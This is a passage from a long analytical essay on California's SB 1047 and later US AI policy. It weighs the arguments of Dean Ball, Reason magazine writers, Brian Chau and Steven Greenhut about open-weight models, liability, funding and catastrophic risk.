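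Ball's rebuttal partly conceded the point. He asked how an uncertain prediction could count as knowingly false testimony, and suggested that the provision might not stand. But in the same paragraph he said that any developer who turned out to be incorrect risked four years in jail. If an uncertain prediction can't be knowingly false, developers would not have faced jail just for being wrong. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August. By then, AI companies had spent months warning loudly that start-up founders would go to prison, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

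### Would it have outlawed new open-source models?

A developer who could not make the safety determination could still release a model, but had to prevent people from using its hazardous capabilities and from building derivatives that caused critical harm. A company that publishes a model's weights could probably do neither. It would also find the safety determination hard to make, because the determination had to account for "posttraining modifications", which for an open model include any changes outsiders might make.

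Ball quoted the bill's release duties but left out the words that introduce them. According to Mowshowitz, the bill asked for "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to achieve those ends. This is milder than a duty to prevent all misuse, but nobody knew what a reasonable safeguard on published model weights would look like.

Mowshowitz wrote that derivative models were fine by default, and that almost all open models are derivatives. Ball accepted this for the sake of argument, but replied that a right to modify models is worth little if nobody can publish an original. Ball admitted that he should have said "new open-source foundation models".

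The other way to avoid the heavier duties was the automatic exemption for models weaker than one that had already qualified. Open models are usually weaker than the leading ones, so this might have covered most of them. But it only worked if a leading company had certified its own model as safe. If all of them had chosen the heavier duties instead, open developers would have had no qualifying model to compare theirs with. Mowshowitz himself thought the provision was a loophole.

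The word "outlaw" was therefore wrong for every open model that existed in February 2024, but it was a fair warning about future open models at the frontier. The cost thresholds Wiener later added exempted cheaper models and small fine-tuners, but they would not have helped a company like Meta publish the weights of a model that cost more than $100 million to train.

More fundamentally, Mowshowitz argued that if asking whether an open model is safe amounts to banning it, its defenders have admitted that it isn't safe. He made the point more sharply in *AI #179 Part 2* in July 2026, arguing that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. The dilemma is real, and Ball had avoided it in 2024 by assuming from the start that open models make the world safer overall.

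### The law as written

Mowshowitz accused Ball of reading the bill as though officials would enforce every word. He said American law doesn't work that way, and that if it did, everyone would be in jail within the week.

Ball gave a good reply, which was that officials do enforce a lot of law to the letter, as anyone who has tried to build a nuclear power plant knows. Courts can soften a statute, but only through lawsuits that are slow and expensive enough to bankrupt a young company. And if officials do use their discretion, enforcement depends on who they are and on the politics of the day. Two years later, Ball used this worry about discretion to argue for some regulation.

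Ball's prediction of national decline was much weaker. He wrote that if the bill applied to every model distributed in California, it would "likely spell the end of America's leadership in AI", but he didn't estimate what compliance would cost the companies.

### What Ball would have regulated in 2024

Ball was never against all AI regulation. The rebuttal mentions a forthcoming National Affairs article in which he called for reporting requirements for frontier models, and it credits Biden's order with an imperfect version of them. He had also argued for mandatory safety and reliability standards for models in particular industries. So a month before Cruz and Gramm attacked Biden's order in the Journal, Ball publicly supported the kind of reporting that section 4.2 required.

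Ball did not take the catastrophic harms the bill was meant to prevent very seriously. In February he agreed that the harms listed in the bill were bad, but said they were already illegal and that governments already worked to prevent them. He added that safety advocates had made the same warnings about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Ball was blunter in an April email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He wrote that the bill seemed designed to satisfy a small group who saw the spread of AI as a threat to humanity's existence. He called its scenarios, in which models break the law on their own and weights "escape" from data centres, "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He put the damage the bill covered at tens of millions of dollars, but the text he had quoted in February said $500 million.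 The email also left out the first item on the bill's list, a person using a model to make a weapon of mass destruction, which doesn't require the model to act on its own.

Ball's tone was quite different in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after Newsom's veto. He still thought the governor was wise to veto a bill that tried to do too much, and complained that the public debate had hardly touched on its requirement that data centres check their customers. But he described the AI safety movement as a long-term friend that had seen the future before he did. He suggested splitting the bill into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and expected that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible.

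Ball feared that the movement would instead join unions and anti-misinformation campaigners to regulate every use of AI. Anyone seeking a contract with the state of California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. This complicates the common free-market advice to regulate the use of AI and leave the models alone. Regulating use can mean punishing someone who commits fraud with AI, or it can mean requiring people to fill in a form before any new use. Ball thought the second kind could do more damage than a narrow law on frontier models.

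### The Action Plan and SB 53

At the White House, Ball was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography *Dean Woodley Ball*. The administration released the plan in July 2025. Ball later wrote that the hacking abilities of advanced models figured prominently in it.

He left in August, while SB 53 was moving through California's legislature. The bill resembled what he had suggested after the veto, since it covered transparency and whistleblowers and dropped SB 1047's liability provisions. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he put the odds that Newsom would sign it by the end of September at roughly 75 percent. He doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".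 He called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

By then he was also talking about catastrophe differently. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research was "a real threat model, obviously". He still opposed most regulation because he feared locking in bad rules too early. He also thought a democratic government was supposed to react to events, an approach that is sensible when the first event is small.

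In February 2026, Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that American law had no safety standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies building them, and no testing requirements for AI systems built by other AI systems. He said the country relied mostly on faith in the companies. He still did not want to impose such standards, because he doubted policymakers could design them well.

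### After Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Ball responded with *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, which the Foundation for American Innovation lists under 19 April 2026. The Hindustan Times carried the full text. Neither says where it first appeared.

Ball rejected three policies in the article. He argued that if the government took over the AI companies, it would struggle to employ the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of their research staff, and taxpayers would have to fund the data centres. A licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would have to understand too many kinds of risk, would attract political pressure from all sides and would concentrate too much power over a general technology. Although America had done well by leaving computers and the internet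 mostly alone, he wrote that "AI really is different", so laissez-faire was unlikely to work either.

Ball asked instead for transparency about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. He suggested that Congress could turn the laws of California and New York into a national standard, and that the government could pay for specialised testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. A network of private organisations would verify companies' safety claims.

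Ball also wrote that Mythos was no great surprise, because people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI models for years. This is in tension with his 2024 email, in which he accused some of those forecasters of putting science fiction into law. One of SB 1047's four critical harms was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but the article does not mention the bill.

He explained himself more fully in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, where he gives four reasons for regulating catastrophic risk:

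- Large-scale death and destruction are very bad.
- National defence is one of the main reasons to have a state at all.
- Markets give companies too little reason to prevent such harms. If a hacker used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the victims could recover at most the $800 billion that Ball said the company was worth.
- Security agencies will get involved in dangerous models anyway, and unless the law limits their role they may try to keep the technology for themselves.

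The third reason fills a gap in his 2024 argument that the harms were already illegal. Their illegality may deter the hacker but does little to change what the developer does. In the new example, the company would pay for no more than 16 percent of the damage, so even a perfect system of lawsuits would leave it with too little incentive to be careful. A supporter of SB 1047 could have used this reasoning in 2024, since it doesn't depend on Mythos. Mythos changed only how probable the $5 trillion in damage looked.

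Ball thought the fourth might matter most. He said most libertarians had responded to the threat of state control by denying that catastrophic risks exist, which would at best delay that control briefly. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, he called this a factual mistake and also a political one, because once something frightening happened, officials would panic and impose harsher rules than necessary.

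Trump's order of June 2026 set up testing that was officially voluntary, but Ball argued in *What Should Be Done* that it created a licensing system in practice. The administration had cut off public access to Fable, a version of Mythos with heavy safeguards, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. *Leviathan Waking* compares this to a country with no drug regulator that bans a cancer drug indefinitely after a few patients go to hospital. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

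In 2024 Ball feared that a safety law would give officials too much discretion. In 2026, with no federal safety statute in force, officials used more discretion than SB 1047 would have given them. This weakens the assumption that having no law means little interference, though it doesn't prove that a statute would have restrained them.

In *What Should Be Done*, Ball also apologized for not fighting harder inside the White House against colleagues who treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic risk. He said he had been arguing against that position for nearly two years, which fits his post after the veto but not his email to Cowen five months before that post. *What Should Be Done* opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it is a view of OpenAI, "official or unofficial", which suggests some tie to the company.

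Ball kept much of his earlier outlook. *Before Leviathan Wakes* opposes laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and design, as well as pauses and bans on AI development. Ball remains sceptical that AI will turn on humanity of its own accord, and he defines catastrophic risk as extreme damage from human misuse, whereas SB 1047 also covered harm that AI caused by acting on its own.

### Private bodies that check safety claims

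Private verification is the most distinctive part of Ball's programme, and he proposed it in 2025, before Mythos. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the steps. A legislature authorises a commission to license private organisations that have technical credibility and are independent of the industry. Each organisation publishes safety and security standards. AI developers may seek certification from one of these organisations, which then audits them about once a year. The post compares this to London's junior stock market, where private advisers confirm that a company meets the rules for joining, monitor it and report breaches to the exchange.

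This is free-market regulation in the sense that developers choose whether to take part and several verifiers can compete. The state still has a licensing role, but it licenses the verifiers rather than the developers. Ball named METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test frontier models, as early examples of such verifiers.

SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits. After the veto, Ball gave the creation of an AI auditing industry, overseen by a regulator, as one reason he called the bill sweeping. His later plan would also create an auditing industry overseen by a public body, but it leaves out the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

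*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), published on the law-and-economics site Truth on the Market, doubts that the verifiers in Ball's private governance proposal would be truly independent. It also objects that treating "AI" as one thing hides the differences between layers of the technology, so that any risk can seem to justify sweeping oversight. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the proposal but argues that it depends on companies developing AI in a competitive market. Its market incentives would disappear if governments moved the work into secret programmes. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that private governance cannot do everything a government can. Their essay appeared in the newsletter of Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a policy fellow.

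Another problem, raised by a reader in the Hyperdimensional comment thread *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*, is that inspectors would be checking companies against safety frameworks the companies wrote. According to this reader, Ball accepted that this was circular and expected the standards to converge with experience. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the lack of good tests is a reason to adopt the plan. Nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough, it argues, and a paying market for verification would draw money and talent into working that out.

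Ball has another reason to want the expertise outside government. In June he reported that senior officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Private testers are harder to silence that way, though an administration willing to do this could also pressure the commission that licenses them.

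Prominent AI executives supported a related idea in the summer of 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and say that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead, which is closer to what Ball rejects.

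In his April article, Ball does not discuss open-weight models, the subject of his main complaint in 2024. An auditor can confirm that a company's safeguards work on the company's own servers, but once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards. Certifying the original developer does not prevent this.

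## Reason magazine on SB 1047: open-source models and the bill's sponsors

Ball wrote his complaint about open-weight models for people who follow AI policy closely. In August 2024, shortly before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, the libertarian magazine Reason made much the same complaint to general readers in *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*. A companion piece, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, focuses more on the people behind the bill than on the bill itself.

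Brian Chau wrote the companion piece. His Reason author page, *Brian Chau*, lists him as executive director of Alliance for the Future. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, lists that group as a fellow opponent in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. So Chau was campaigning against the bill while he wrote about it, and Reason disclosed his job.

### The open-source argument, clause by clause

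The first article argues that SB 1047 held developers responsible for derivatives of their models, even though nobody can foresee what strangers will do with a model they download. As a result, the article says, developers would stop publishing their models, which would hurt start-ups that rely on free ones.

The writer correctly described the bill's definition of a derivative, which includes unmodified copies of a model and copies combined with other software. Ordinary use of an open model, such as downloading it or building an app around it, therefore creates derivatives at once.

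The enrolled text of SB 1047 also imposed real duties on developers. They had to describe in detail how their tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards. Before publishing a model's weights, a company therefore had to consider what the model could do once someone had removed its refusals. It also had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

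The account of liability is less reliable. The writer said developers would need "superhuman foresight" to stop bad actors from misusing their models. The enrolled bill required reasonable care and prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer who had tested a model properly had a defence if someone misused it anyway. Mowshowitz made this point in his *Guide to SB 1047*, noting that reasonable care is the usual standard in common law and doesn't require preventing all harm. The writer had a better case against the July text, which still required "reasonable assurance".

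The writer also counted one duty twice, first listing weapons, cyberattacks and comparable harms to public safety, then saying that the bill "further" required developers to prevent "critical harms", and calling that term a vague catch-all. "Critical harm" was the bill's name for the harms already listed. One item on the list, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, was indeed vague.

Three provisions of the enrolled bill would have helped the writer's case, but the article mentions none of them:

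- The attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages, on top of the capped penalties. A first penalty for a $100 million model could not exceed $10 million, but damages for a large cyberattack could run to hundreds of millions.
- The bill voided any contract term that waived liability for breaking it, or that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access. Open-source licences nearly always disclaim liability, and a company that gives its model away has no revenue from those users to cover the risk.
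- In judging reasonable care, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Some of those developers would keep their weights private, which lets them watch for misuse, block a user or fix a fault after release. An open developer's protocol could easily look worse beside theirs.

A cautious company might well have kept its best model closed. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reached a similar conclusion about Meta, which can restrict what its models will do but probably can't stop others from removing the restrictions. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, told Fortune (2024) that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable matched positions his company had taken before, but he objected to how it was written.

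The usual objection to such liability is that the wrongdoer should be held responsible. *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a point like Ball's about the MacBook. It cites MafiaBoy, a Canadian teenager who used a personal computer to knock several large websites offline in 2000, but nobody thought of prosecuting Microsoft. By the same logic, if a hacker fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the damage is the hacker's fault.

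The hacker is certainly at fault, but the law can hold two people responsible for one injury. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver may have to pay for the crash along with the driver. The lender's liability depends on how much they knew or should have known, and developers would have learned what their models could do from the tests that SB 1047 required.

### The missing threshold

Neither Reason article mentions that SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, or gives the bill's thresholds of $100 million and 10^26 operations. The first article ends by calling the bill a "death knell to open-source AI development", which suggests that it threatened even a student with a small model.

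In July 2024 Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the bill's threshold. The bill therefore would not have covered the leading American open-weight model of that summer or anything built on it, though it might have covered the model's successors.

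Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, made a sound argument that the bill could hurt small companies. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which is best known for an image generator. He accepted that the bill was aimed at frontier models from large companies, but warned that it might suppress open releases on which researchers and small businesses depend. On this account, start-ups would have no paperwork to file with the state, but they would lose free access to advanced models because the developers of those models had become nervous about releasing them.

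Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) was also more careful than Reason on this point, though much angrier in tone. It predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI", because liability would make each powerful release somewhat riskier. The bill's text could support this prediction because it was limited to frontier models. Newsom's veto meant that nobody could test it.

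### What survived the August amendments

The first article quotes an annual "certification under penalty of perjury" and says independent audits would start in 2028. Plural Policy reproduces a summary of an earlier version of the bill that includes both details, so the writer had read a real version of it. But according to Tech Policy Press, the bill advanced on 15 August with amendments that replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, so the perjury complaint was out of date before the Assembly voted on 28 August.

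The enrolled bill replaced it with the signed statement of compliance. For that statement, the developer would have had to assess each year the risk that its own protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm, even if everyone followed it. This would have given the attorney general a list of the company's weak points, which is useful for safety but could hurt the company in a lawsuit.

The amendments kept the audits and moved them up to 2026, so the article had understated that burden. The bill also became stricter about models that companies use only in-house. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July text as banning commercial or public use of unreasonably risky models, and could not tell what this meant for private use. The enrolled bill banned any use of such models beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

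Open-source developers also worried about the bill's shutdown rules, though the article does not mention this concern. A developer's duty to be able to shut down its model did not extend to copies on other people's computers, but a separate clause covered some of those copies. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to be able to switch off the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. Neither rule covered a start-up running a copy on its own few servers.

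None of this won over the bill's fiercest critics. Chau's newsletter, From the New World, joked that the bill had gone from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice.

### Two start-ups and one model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model and two start-ups fine-tune it, one spending $2 million on computing and the other $12 million. Under the bill's $10 million threshold, it seems that only the second start-up would take over the duties for its own version.

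But a fine-tuner became a developer only by both spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Akin Gump estimated that 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million in 2024, or at least $1 million for every 10^24. At that price, $12 million buys at most 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The second start-up would have had to spend about $30 million to reach it. If computing became 60 percent cheaper, $12 million would be enough.

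| | Start-up spending $2 million | Start-up spending $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Operations at 2024 prices | At most 2 × 10^24 | At most 1.2 × 10^25 |
| July text | Derivative of the original | Derivative of the original |
| Enrolled text, read literally | Not a derivative through fine-tuning, and not a new covered model | Derivative of the original |
| Enrolled text, if computing costs 60 percent less | No change | New covered model, with the start-up as its developer |

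The July row follows Foley & Lardner's description, which gives a computing limit for fine-tuned derivatives but no minimum cost. Under that version, the original company would have had duties regarding both start-ups' models, as Reason's writer feared.

Suppose criminals used the second start-up's version to attack a water system and did $600 million of damage. At 2024 prices, the start-up would not count as a "developer" and would have broken no duty under SB 1047, though other laws would apply to it. The attorney general could sue the original company, but would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing what further training could do to the model. Reason was right that the original developer kept its duty after someone else had spent $12 million changing the model, but wrong to suggest that someone else's misuse would be enough to make the developer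 liable.

The $2 million version is harder to classify. Even if it was not a derivative, the original company still had to test how people might modify its model, and could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would materially enable a critical harm. A court could decide that the release had enabled the attack, however the modified copy was classified. Someone who only wants to remove safeguards needs far less than $10 million, so lawmakers should worry most about the cheap copies.

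Lawyers also disagreed about the clause. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, described fine-tuned derivatives as copies made with *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, but the enrolled text covers those "not exceeding" that amount. Reason's writer called the bill ambiguous, and this was a better example of ambiguity than any in the article.

### Li, Ng and the supporters' reply

Both articles rely on Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist. She said SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development" and cripple academic and public-sector research, because universities can't advance without collaboration and access to models.

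Universities were not going to spend $100 million on a training run, and the public ones may have been exempt. The bill defined a developer as a "person", and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to leave out a state university. Li's argument, like Brooks's, therefore depends on the supply of open models. Researchers who study how a model works need its weights, and a company that sells access through a website doesn't provide them. Reason also quoted a group from the University of California and more than 20 other institutions that made the same argument.

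The bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support academic research, but the cluster would be built only if the legislature later funded it. Even a well-funded cluster would not have replaced a free copy of a model that cost $100 million to train.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs a fund that starts AI companies, had a broader objection. In a letter to readers, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he wrote that the bill made "a fundamental mistake of regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". Chau quotes this and Ng's comparison of AI models to electric motors, whose good uses vastly outnumber the bad.

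The motor comparison works well for ordinary harms. People accept that motors will occasionally be misused because the damage is small and the benefits are enormous. The comparison is less useful for catastrophes, because a model with a million good uses for every bad one could still do more harm than good if the bad one killed enough people. Ng needed to argue that the harm from even the worst use of a frontier model would be limited, or that the bill would do little to prevent that use.

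Not all of Ng's proposals follow his distinction. He said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standards for watermarking AI-generated content, and more investment in red teaming. The ban would regulate an application, but a watermarking standard applies to the technology that produces the content, whatever someone uses it for, and red teaming tests the model itself. SB 1047 would have required developers to do much of that testing at their own expense.

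The bill's supporters answered the open-source complaint on a campaign website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. They said a developer could openly release any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining it was safe enough. Wiener told TechCrunch, as quoted in Platformer, that he had already made significant changes to suit the open-source community. The enrolled bill reserved one of the nine seats on its new Board of Frontier Models for a member of that community, and the board would have had to approve any change to the computing thresholds.

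Mowshowitz was blunter, telling Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped an open release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Understanding AI found this convincing for truly existential risks but much less so for everyday ones, since trucks are not banned even though people misuse them.

SB 1047 dealt with harms between those two extremes. Its $500 million threshold excluded almost anything one person could do with a truck, but it was far below human extinction. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide without help from a frontier model. Mowshowitz's answer is persuasive for a model that could help start a pandemic. For one that makes a half-billion-dollar cyberattack slightly easier, the benefits of open release deserve some weight, and the bill's word "unreasonable" left room for a court to consider them. Nobody could predict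 how much weight a court would give them, so a company deciding whether to publish a model still faced the uncertainty that Reason described.

Reason also cited two federal agencies in favour of open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had advised the government in July against "immediately" restricting the weights of the largest models, and the Federal Trade Commission had praised open models for their effects on competition and price. The first agency also recommended that the government keep watching for risks that might justify restrictions later, so its advice did not amount to a finding that open weights were safe.

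### The money behind the Center for AI Safety

In his article, Chau wrote little about what SB 1047 required. He argued that lawmakers had listened to "one-sided narratives" from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that helped sponsor the bill. He tied the wider movement to three rich donors: Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. *From the New World*'s *Block SB 1047* was harsher, calling the nonprofit "an extremist organization".

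Chau was right about the centre's funding. Fortune also reported that it received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with its money and takes the risk of human extinction seriously. But in California a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose and promote it, and SB 1047 had three. Chau doesn't mention the other two. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written by a supporter, names them as Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security Project Action, whose parent is better known for its work on guaranteed income.

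Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, was also safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. A reader may fairly ask whether an adviser to one AI company should help write rules for its competitors. The connection is worth knowing, but it is less suspicious because xAI would have had to obey the same rules if it trained a covered model. Quach also reported a political motive for the bill, the fear that a re-elected Trump would undo federal work on AI safety, as he later did with Biden's order.

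The opposition had far more money behind it, mostly from businesses. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers lengthy letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Local News Matters describes another letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, who said the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Chau put the safety movement's resources at hundreds of millions of dollars. Google's parent company takes in about that much in a day, though it spends only a tiny part of it on lobbying.

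Some of the scientists Chau quotes had business interests too. Li had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that organised one of the letters against the bill. Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who argued that SB 1047 would make the world less safe, co-founded Databricks, which had released its own open model that spring.

Chau openly cited letters from the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz as proof of a broad backlash, but he treated the other side's donors as a reason to distrust that side. The bill's supporters also questioned their opponents' motives. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused the leading AI companies of calling for regulation and then opposing it when someone tried to regulate them.

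Funding is a reason to check a claim because it can explain why someone would make the claim even if it were false. If a group would warn of disaster whatever the evidence showed, because its donors pay for warnings, then its warnings carry no information. A reader who learns this should return to their earlier estimate of the danger but has no reason to lower it further. To justify a lower estimate, Chau needed evidence about what AI models can do.

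Agreement from people without the funding is also useful evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, and he backed SB 1047. Grants to the Center for AI Safety don't explain his opinion. Likewise, many academics who disliked the bill had no start-up to protect.

### Was there an expert consensus?

Chau contrasted the centre with "mainstream experts" and wrote that lawmakers had been unaware how far its warnings were from the views of the broader AI community. As an example, he quoted a 2023 sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", and attributed it to the centre. The centre did publish it, but hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

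AI experts were divided over SB 1047. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the technique behind today's models. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it. Stoica was the first to sign an *Open Letter* urging Newsom to veto it, followed by two Berkeley colleagues and 225 other people.

A survey gives a better idea of opinion than a list of famous names. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals about the future of AI. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more. About two thirds also thought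 good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

These figures show that the worry extended beyond a few people on a donor's payroll. But they are guesses about something that has never happened, and only about 15 percent of the people invited took part. They can't show that the danger is real or that SB 1047 was a good response to it.

Chau also treated the bill as if it depended on the claim of extinction risk. The enrolled text never mentions extinction, and the legislature's findings refer to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Chau did not answer a reader who might find talk of extinction absurd but still want a company to check whether its model can help someone attack a hospital's power supply.

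His other evidence is about political mood. He said that legislators and regulators had changed their minds as they "caught up to the available evidence", and cited the new Republican platform, the Federal Trade Commission's support for open models, and Representative Jennifer Wexton, who used AI to recover her voice after a neurological condition took it. Wexton's story shows how much the technology can help people, but none of the three examples is evidence about weapons or cyberattacks. The mood in Sacramento was also different, and later that month the Assembly passed the bill by a ratio of three to one.

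### Tyler Cowen on the death of AI safety

For support, Chau quotes a Bloomberg column by Tyler Cowen, the economist who had published Ball's email about the bill in April. Cowen was responding to a bipartisan plan for AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had unveiled in May 2024. The plan emphasised investment. Cowen declared that "AI safety is dead" and wrote that the plan suggested the federal government was "more interested in accelerating AI than hindering it".

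This was a reasonable judgement about power in Washington, since Congress passed no frontier safety law that year or the next. But a movement can lose a political fight and still be right about the risk, so the column did not help Chau answer whether frontier models were dangerous. The judgement was a poor forecast for the country as a whole. California's Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 to 1 the same month, and by the end of 2025 both California and New York had enacted frontier safety laws.

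In April 2025 Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he considered OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence, a view that most researchers did not share. Someone who believes that can still oppose safety laws, for instance because he thinks the benefits are too large to delay or that officials will regulate badly. But he can't easily argue that the models are too weak to help anyone do harm, and Chau's article needed an argument of that kind to justify calling the bill "doomsday-driven".

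## Steven Greenhut's columns and the claim that catastrophic harms are theoretical

In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, Steven Greenhut argued in the Orange County Register that the harms the bill targeted had never happened, a version of the argument that Chau's article lacked. Reason ran the column nationally as *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*.

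Greenhut's evidence was a letter that urged Newsom to veto the bill and called the harms it was meant to prevent "theoretical". He disclosed that his employer, R Street, had signed the letter. Nearly everything in the column about the evidence for catastrophic harm is quoted from that letter.

Greenhut also argued that legislators can't understand AI, that their fears come from films, that start-ups would bear the cost, and that any real danger would be for the federal government to handle.

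### Can legislators regulate what they don't understand?

Greenhut mainly complained that California's politicians lacked humility. The state promises to end poverty, he wrote, but can't pay unemployment benefits without sending billions of dollars to fraudsters. He remembered testifying about a vaping bill in another state, where lawmakers passed the devices around and looked baffled. That experience made him doubt that many California lawmakers understood AI models.

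*Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*, the version of Greenhut's column on the website of his employer, the R Street Institute, has a better example. Before voting for the bill, Assembly member Jim Wood admitted that he knew "very little" about AI. He said he would rather get it wrong than have nobody do anything.

That is not reassuring to hear from a legislator, but legislators also regulate medicines and aircraft that they couldn't design. They usually set a goal and leave the technical work to people who know more, as SB 1047 did. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and chosen their own tests. The California Legislature also reserved seats on the bill's nine-member Board of Frontier Models for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and for two academics who work on AI.

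Greenhut joked that anyone who understood AI as well as its designers would be a billionaire in Mountain View, not a state employee in Orangevale. The bill might have made such experts even harder to recruit, because it barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. A leading researcher might have had to give up valuable shares to serve. Still, checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes less skill than building the model.

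His description of the new bureaucracy was also partly out of date. He quoted "a Senate analysis" to show that the bill would establish a state entity to oversee the development of AI models. The words match the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, which still contained the Frontier Model Division. The board that remained after August had narrower duties.

Greenhut called AI an "almost unknowingly complex technology". Such complexity is a good reason to distrust a law that dictates how engineers build a model, but a weaker objection to one that requires them to test it, since testing is how people find out what a complex system does.

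### Fears from the cinema

Greenhut wrote that California wanted to control AI before it became self-aware, as in *The Terminator*, and that lawmakers hoped to stop a "fictional catastrophe" from a dystopian film. He had made the same argument after the Senate passed the bill, in the R Street Institute's *Ham-fisted bills threaten California's tech leadership*, which quoted the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissing the bill's concerns as "speculative fiction about imagined threats". He added that developers would have to mitigate "every conceivable harm", though the bill left out most of the AI harms that people were reporting.

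SB 1047 doesn't mention self-awareness. The first critical harm it lists is a mass-casualty weapons attack, which Greenhut quoted just before his remark about films. People have committed such attacks without AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that a chatbot would have made the cult deadlier, but that question is about chemistry and AI, not films.

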